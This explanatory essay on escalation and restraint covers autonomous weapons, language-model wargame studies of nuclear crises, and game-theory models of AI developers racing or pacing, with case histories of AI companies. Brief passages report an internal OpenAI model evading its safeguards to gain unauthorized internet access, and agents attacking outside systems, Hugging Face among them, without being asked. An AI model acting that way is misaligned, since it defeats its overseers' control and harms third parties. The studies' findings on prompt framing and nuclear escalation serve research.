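The exchange of warnings in 2023 resembled the exchange of zones in the North Sea, but neither side then sank neutral merchant ships on a comparable scale. Ukraine had a strong reason to be careful because it depended on foreign ships for its exports and on foreign governments for its weapons. The later attacks show that this restraint had limits. Uncrewed weapons make it cheaper to keep fighting, which can prolong a war of attrition. Shipowners and their crews again bore some of the damage.

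### Weapons that respond on their own

A side can also let machines decide when to fire. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) studied this with a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis where autonomous weapons were common. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by how much freedom they gave their machines.

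Automation reduces the response lag. That could help a defender respond to a seizure before the attacker digs in, but it also removes the time people have to notice a mistake. If the Soviet submarine B-59 had carried an automatic firing system in 1962, it might have fired in the few minutes the crew needed to recognise the American signals.

RAND also judged that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, which matches Altman's argument about tripwires and Lin-Greenberg's results. An attacker that destroys an uncrewed post kills nobody, so it has less reason to expect a war. RAND's evidence came from a single game, though, which shows that unintended escalation at machine speed is possible but not how likely it is.

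### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments give the decisions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tested in that study were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in rare cases to nuclear attack. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now several generations old.

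*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three later language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six matches against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

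The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Eight were concessions, with values from −95 for complete surrender to −5 for a symbolic gesture. A return to the starting positions was 0, and conventional war went up to 100. Nuclear signalling began at 125 and actual nuclear strikes at 450. A threat to destroy cities was at 850, and all-out nuclear war was at 1,000. The models received descriptions of the rungs but not the numbers.

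The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of its 14 appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 matches. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the threats at 850 and 950 also count, so the figures probably overstate how often a model fired a weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice through simulated accidents, which sometimes raised a nuclear-level choice by one to three rungs.

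Across more than 600 choices, no model picked any of the eight conciliatory rungs, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times.

Opponents rarely eased off in response to nuclear moves, doing so after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or higher, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. These results are in line with what Douglass and colleagues found in real crises.

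### How the rules favoured escalation

The scoring helps explain why no player conceded. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, and it moved further when the gap between the two rungs was larger. A five-point lead won the match. A player that conceded while its rival kept fighting therefore lost territory, and the rules offered no settlement that would benefit both sides. The models did not see the rungs' values, but they followed the territorial balance from turn to turn.

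Under another rule, a threat against cities, at 850 or 950, counted as only 350 until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The rule was meant to represent the importance of the first nuclear strike, but it also rewarded a player for making one. Nuclear fighting weakened both sides' armed forces, but the scoring Payne describes included no penalty for dead civilians. In the terms of the invented three-move game, Payne's rules made the stake (the territory) decisive and left out most of the harm a real contest would cause.

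The prompts also discouraged compromise. In one scenario, allies would defect if the models backed down. In another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A model that followed these instructions had little reason to compromise, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence of how it would behave if compromise could benefit it.

The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models when there was no deadline, usually while holding back. In the eight matches with a deadline, it escalated to 450 or higher every time and won six. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, though he notes that an outsider cannot prove it. The scenarios with deadlines were also the ones about national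 survival, an imminent first strike and winner-takes-all prizes, so time pressure was not the only difference.

The matches in which a model played itself are also hard to compare, because their scenarios differed. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn in a match about a rising power challenging a declining one. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, but their match was about keeping allies.

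### Asking for advice instead

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise on those decisions than to make them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended an option from a short list for each one. The models had no opponent to beat and no territory to win. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

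The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which appears far more restrained in this one than in Payne's matches.

Part of that contrast arises because the two studies count differently. Payne counts matches, and a match with many turns offers many chances to cross a threshold. His appendix lists 28 choices at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 650 choices in total. Even if every player had made one more such choice on its final turn, the rate would be about 11 per cent. The gap in nuclear threats is clearer, since at least 40 per cent of all choices in Payne's matches were at the level of nuclear signalling or above.

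The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy between states. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and mentioned a nuclear strike made three of the eight models more likely to choose a nuclear option, by up to 8 percentage points.

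Other changes in wording have larger effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play a country that could win outright by destroying a rival without nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was a move in an academic game. A model can therefore make choices in a game that it would decline to make in another setting.

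Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They reran part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score per country was 6.37 with the original instructions. It fell to 2.76 when they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, and to 3.33 when they made its answers less random. They tested only one model and did not measure whether countries still achieved their aims when they escalated less. A government could use such instructions, but a user who wanted aggressive advice could presumably tell the model to look for ways to escalate.

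None of these four experiments compared its results with those of people playing the same game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did, using a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. They found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that the models' choices shifted with details of the scenario. People are not a perfect standard either, since experts disagree and players don't feel the fear that a real war would cause. But Lin-Greenberg's teams could write their own plans, and several combined a threat with a diplomatic protest. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions and let the models reject every listed option, the models did so in 40 of 136 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. On arms-control questions, every model that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation, a kind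 of bargain that Payne's players could not make.

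## Models of AI developers widening deployment

An AI developer can widen the contested area by entering a rival's market or by selling a capability that other developers have held back as too risky. The rival can respond by releasing a matching capability, cutting prices or weakening its own safeguards. Price cuts usually benefit customers, whereas weaker safeguards can put outsiders at risk. Restraint between developers can therefore be good or bad for everyone else, depending on what they refrain from doing.

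### Entering on a small scale

A newcomer often does best if the established company leaves it alone. In *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, Gelman and Salop (1982) worked out when it will do so. In their basic model, the newcomer commits to a price and a maximum number of customers. The established company then sets one price for everybody. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or the established company if the prices are equal.

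Suppose there are 100 buyers who each want one unit and would pay up to 10, and neither company has production costs. The established company has been earning 1,000. An entrant arrives with room for K customers at a price of p. If the established company matches that price, it keeps all 100 buyers and earns 100p. If it tolerates the entrant, it can go on charging 10 to the remaining 100 − K buyers. It does at least as well by tolerating the entrant if

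10(100 − K) ≥ 100p.

The entrant can therefore charge up to 10 − K/10. (Gelman and Salop assumed that the established company tolerates entry when the two choices are equally profitable.)

| Entrant's limit (K) | Highest tolerated price | Entrant earns | Established company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 187.5 | 750 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 500 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 187.5 | 250 |
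| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entrant does best by serving 50 customers at a price of 5, and it benefits from being unable to serve more. To win those customers back, the established company would have to give the same discount to its other 50 customers, and would gain nothing overall. But if the entrant had room for 60 customers at that price, the established company would earn 400 by tolerating it and 500 by matching its price. It would match, and the entrant would sell nothing.

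A promise to stay small would not work, because an entrant would want to serve more customers once it had been left alone. Gelman and Salop noted that a company might add capacity secretly or buy extra output from subcontractors. They thought a product designed to appeal to few people could be a more convincing limit, since changing the design would require new equipment or advertising. An AI developer can often rent more computing power, so a promise to cap its number of customers may not be believable. Building a tool for one profession might be a more believable limit, unless the developer can easily adapt the underlying model to other uses.

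In the earlier example of salami tactics, the defender had less left to fight for after each step. Tolerating a small entry does not weaken the established company's response to a later expansion, because it can still cut its price, provided customers can easily switch back. If the entrant expanded to 75 customers at a price of 5, the established company would earn 500 by matching that price and 250 by tolerating the expansion, so it would match.

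The established company can also avoid the dilemma if it can identify the entrant's customers and offer a discount only to them. Airlines did this with restricted fares, and an AI company that negotiates each large contract separately could do the same.

Companies do not always tolerate small rivals when the model predicts they will. In the winter of 1981–82, Continental Airlines cut its fare for one-stop flights across the United States. It had a small market share and limited capacity, but its rivals matched the fare even on their non-stop flights, and Continental claimed to be puzzled. In *Coexistence of Small and Dominant Firms in Bertrand Competition*, Cracau and Sadrieh (2016) found support for the theory in laboratory markets with a single dominant company. But when they gave the small companies lower costs, those companies' profits fell because the dominant ones responded more aggressively.

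### Restraint and the response lag

A company can match a rival's published price within hours, but it may need months to notice that the rival has weakened a safeguard, or to build a model as capable as the rival's new one. Until the company responds, the rival keeps the whole advantage.

Suppose two developers compete over many periods. Each earns R per period while both hold back. If one stops holding back, it earns T per period until the other responds k periods later. Both then escalate permanently and earn P each per period, where T > R > P. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now. It is lower for a company that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

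Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaking restraint brings T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ).

Comparing the two shows that restraint lasts if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is one half, so the discount factor must be at least one half.

| Response lag in periods (k) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
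|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

For example, a company with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 would hold back if its rival could respond within six months, but not if the rival needed seven. Developers should therefore find it easier to maintain restraint over prices and public features than over safeguards or internal research, which are harder for a rival to observe.

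The formula assumes that the rival always notices a breach eventually and then never returns to restraint. A shorter punishment would deter less. But permanent escalation is dangerous if companies sometimes misread each other, because one mistake would end restraint for good.

### Retaliation in another market

A company that cannot profitably fight off an entrant at home may still be able to retaliate elsewhere. Gelman and Salop extended their model to two companies that each dominate one market and enter the other's on a small scale. With the numbers used above, each company earns 1,000 if both stay at home. If only one enters its rival's market, it earns 1,250, and if both enter, each earns 750.

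The company whose market is under attack gains nothing by cutting its prices at home, but it gains 250 by entering the attacker's market, so the attacker has good reason to expect it to enter. If the contest is repeated and each company can respond one period later, this threat keeps both out of each other's markets when the discount factor is at least 250/500, or 0.5.

In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that meeting in several markets gives companies no extra reason to hold back if the companies are identical, the markets are identical and the cost per unit is constant. A company that expects retaliation in every market can stop holding back in all of them at once, so its gain grows as fast as its punishment.

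Contact across markets can help when the markets differ. Suppose market A has the payoffs used above (5, 3 and 1), and market B has a greater temptation, with payoffs of 9, 3 and 1. The discount factor is 0.7 and the response lag is one period. Mutual escalation lowers each company's payoff by 2 per period in each market, a loss with a present value of about 4.7 per market.

| Markets | Immediate gain from breaking restraint | Later loss | Does restraint last? |
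|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 4.7 | Yes |
| B alone | 6 | 4.7 | No |
| A and B linked | 8 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Two markets like B, linked | 12 | 9.3 | No |

The threat in market A is stronger than it needs to be, so companies that link the two markets can use the excess to maintain restraint in market B. An AI developer could similarly threaten to cut prices in one business if its rival released a risky product in another. The same link could also spread a dispute from one market to all the others, which is the commercial counterpart of horizontal escalation. The companies could also use the threat to keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

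### When two developers would slow down

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. The model can explain why developers neglect safety, but not how they might restrain each other, because no developer can respond after seeing a rival speed up.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when AI companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), which they can change at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one.

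Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk may rise as the gap grows, and pausing does not remove it until safety catches up. Development costs nothing, and a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh call the alternative to racing "pacing". When two companies are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed g and face no risk. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait or press on.

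Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises a company's own profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies race and by 10 per cent if both pace. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both companies prefer it as long as the risk of disaster is below 10 per cent a year.

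A leader has a stronger reason to race if its rival will race regardless. Its own extra speed adds 20 points of growth, half of 40, and slowing down would not stop its rival's progress, so it keeps racing until the risk exceeds 20 per cent a year. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The table applies their formulas to these numbers, with a constant risk above the threshold and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year. Values are in years of current profit.

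| Yearly risk while above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Either |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

At 15 per cent, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a slightly more advanced company slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced from the start.

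The result at a risk of 5 per cent a year is more worrying. That risk adds up to a roughly 39 per cent chance of disaster over ten years, but the companies still race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also considered the harm to society. Self-interest therefore protects the public least when the risk is too small to stop the companies racing but still large by other standards.

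Faster progress on safety and greater patience both favour pacing. But pacing is not possible from every starting point. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster, so it keeps racing. The companies also don't always choose the safest form of cooperation, because under some conditions they can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

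In the model, both companies know the risk and where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about both. If one company thought the risk was 5 per cent and the other thought it was 15, the first would prefer to race, and the second might then do best by racing too. The model also has only two companies, so it leaves out the possibility of a third overtaking them while they paced.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

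Developers usually run models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represented this by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, the deployment lag, and only then starts to affect profits and risk. A company that has agreed to pace can secretly race during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first company has a lead that the rival can't close.

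With the invented numbers above, their formulas give the longest deployment lag at which neither company would gain by cheating.

| Yearly risk while above the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | About 6 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

As in the simple formula for the response lag, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. But if the risk is high enough, companies can sustain it however long the lag, because a company that races in secret eventually endangers itself too. The model leaves out the harm that internal AI systems might cause before release, which would make secret racing less attractive.

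Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They could do this by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. Such a commitment would make pacing possible at lower levels of risk but would not guarantee it, because both companies racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the lag.

### People and language models in a development race

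These models assume that companies calculate correctly. Two papers from 2026 test how people and language models behave in a simpler race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants as rival companies, and in every round each participant chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half.

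| Payoff for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine on average. The company ahead at the end won 100, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner or tied company then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

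In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent, and 7 when it is 90 per cent. At the two higher risk levels, both would do much better by choosing Safe.

Holding back is still hard to sustain. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe round wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that round carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies pace themselves mainly because a disaster ruins both of them. The experiment has no such shared danger, since the rival loses nothing if the winner has a setback.

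The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. They played Unsafe somewhat more often at 10 per cent, a condition that the researchers added later. (One figure caption has this the other way round, but the signs of the test statistics and regression estimates agree on it.)

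In one analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This looks like retaliation, but it may also reflect something both members of a pair had in common. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was clear only when both players had just chosen Safe and the analysis accounted for the participant's first move. When participants had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes a cause.

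Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with the 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 17 and 54 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

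GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but that does not make it a good substitute for people in a simulated race, because a model's average can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, whereas people varied widely at every level. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns. People's play included all eleven, but every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

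It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about updating the state of the race after a move and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs.

The models' choices depended strongly on how the prompt described the company's executive. The researchers used six descriptions, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models that received all six, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that let a model make such decisions could switch from restraint to racing by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

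## How AI companies have answered a rival's move into their field

One company's move may follow another's without being a response to it. The best evidence of a response is a decision-maker who cites the rival's move, or a change of plan that little else can explain. By that standard, some well-known episodes between AI companies are clear responses, while others only look like responses.

### Matching a rival's release

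OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable language model, LaMDA, but had held back from releasing it widely, partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation. In December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March. Because Google already had the technology, ChatGPT's release explains Bard's timing better than a technical advance does.

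The hurry seems to have affected Google's safety reviews. In January 2023 the New York Times described a company presentation that proposed a "green lane" for faster reviews and reconsidering how much risk to accept. Bloomberg reported in April that a senior manager, Jen Gennai, had altered an assessment in which her team found Bard unready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior colleagues, who approved a limited experimental launch. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, Google launched Bard after its reviewers had raised concerns.

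Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" in a memo that soon reached the press. OpenAI met the challenge in its main market by holding back in others. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, in what looks like a second response to Gemini 3. Nobody builds such a model in ten days, so Gemini 3 could have affected at most the release date and some of the final work. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the model had been in preparation for months and that the alarm had helped but was not the reason for releasing it that week, though she had an interest in making the company look unhurried.

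### Cutting off a rival's supply

Some AI companies also sell their models to competitors, so they can respond to a rival by refusing to supply it. Windsurf and Cursor, two coding tools, depended on models from outside developers.

In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. About four weeks later, Windsurf's chief executive said Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic said it was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, also said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. His remark makes the cut a clear response to the expected purchase.

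OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Press reports blamed a dispute over Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so there is little reason to think Anthropic caused it. Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Claude became available there again.

The Cursor dispute is better documented. In June 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August.

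Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that the admission concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

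The purchase clearly caused the notice. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so it had to use that right soon or lose it. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, because it sells a competing coding agent, Codex, and Altman and Musk had been feuding for years. It could have given the same reasons whether it wanted to weaken a competitor or feared having its models copied.

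The threat was also fairly weak. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still have reached those models through Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts or through a cloud provider. Musk said he "couldn't care less". But The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* summed up his message to his new staff as a warning that Grok, his company's model, was falling behind. If so, SpaceX would have had a reason to keep outside models available.

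Anthropic did the opposite of OpenAI. Tom Brown, one of its founders, said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. A rival now owned Cursor, yet a year earlier Anthropic had refused to supply a tool that a rival was only expected to buy. The research firm IDC (2026) thought Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing resources was a plausible reason and might outweigh its concerns about competition. If so, Anthropic held back in one market because of what it stood to lose in another, as companies do in models of linked markets.

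OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models instead of cutting it off on 12 November. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reported that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model whose misuse OpenAI had worried about in August. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output.

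That term directly addresses OpenAI's stated complaint, which suggests that the complaint was at least partly sincere. But the protections are not public, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI may also have settled because it was losing sales or because SpaceX paid more. The notice came 76 days before the proposed cutoff, whereas Windsurf had less than a week. The longer period left time to negotiate, much as the delay before the Cuban quarantine gave Moscow time to instruct its captains.

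### Suing over a shopping agent

In July 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Comet, a browser that can shop for its users. Comet's agent logs in to Amazon with a customer's own account, compares products and places orders, so the customer may never look at Amazon's pages or the advertisements on them. Amazon could not keep Perplexity out by cancelling a contract.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025, accusing it of breaking federal and state laws against unauthorized computer access. Amazon said Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer has the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of bullying a smaller company to protect its advertising. The main dispute is whether an agent needs the shop's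 permission as well as the customer's.

In March 2026 the judge issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. About a week later, an appeals court paused the order while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer delay, leaving the case unresolved.

Amazon sued over Comet's conduct, so it was clearly responding to a rival. It was also developing its own shopping assistants, which gave it a commercial reason to sue as well as a legal one. Going to court is slower than blocking an agent, but a win would also bind companies that have not yet entered the market. A lawsuit can therefore deter later entrants, as the chain store in Selten's puzzle hoped to do with a price war.

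### Offers to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a different kind of response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

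His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

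Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. These statements were clearly responses to Amodei, but an endorsement requires almost no sacrifice. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

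Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The article still described OpenAI's version as a promise. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, as had Meta, despite its doubts about a slowdown.

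Revealing hidden progress makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the arrangement with METR may reveal only part of that progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish commercially sensitive information about computing power and training. A rival would want that information to check how fast Anthropic was moving, and without it would have to rely on METR's conclusions.

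Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and described steps the company was already taking. It had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

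The delay was real but limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. It had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay, so it could afford a six-week delay more easily than most companies.

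OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, and limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes both proposals). They may have prepared the essay in advance, since a few hours is little time to write one. OpenAI did not respond to Anthropic's delay with a new delay of its own.

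OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause came after Amodei's first essay but was not a response to it. Lotz (2026) recounted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI acted after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. The pause is evidence that OpenAI would give up time after a scare of its own, but it is little evidence about whether the company would do so because Anthropic had.

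By early December, Anthropic had acted on its commitment and no signatory had openly abandoned one, but the companies were still competing for customers. Two days after its essay on limits, OpenAI announced that more developers and businesses would get Astra through Grok Build. The essay was about how capable future systems should be, so the announcement did not contradict it. But the announcement does show that training new models more slowly does little to restrain the sale of existing ones.

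Amodei thinks that rivals copy good practices even without an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has a stake in it. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race for capability as well as for safety. Amodei accepts that the strategy can work from second place, so on thezvi's view the push for the lead is hard to justify.

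### When nobody meant to widen anything

In 2026, AI agents entered outside systems without authorization several times. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not intended the attack and was not trying to take anything from Hugging Face, so a price cut or a refusal to supply would have made little sense as a response.

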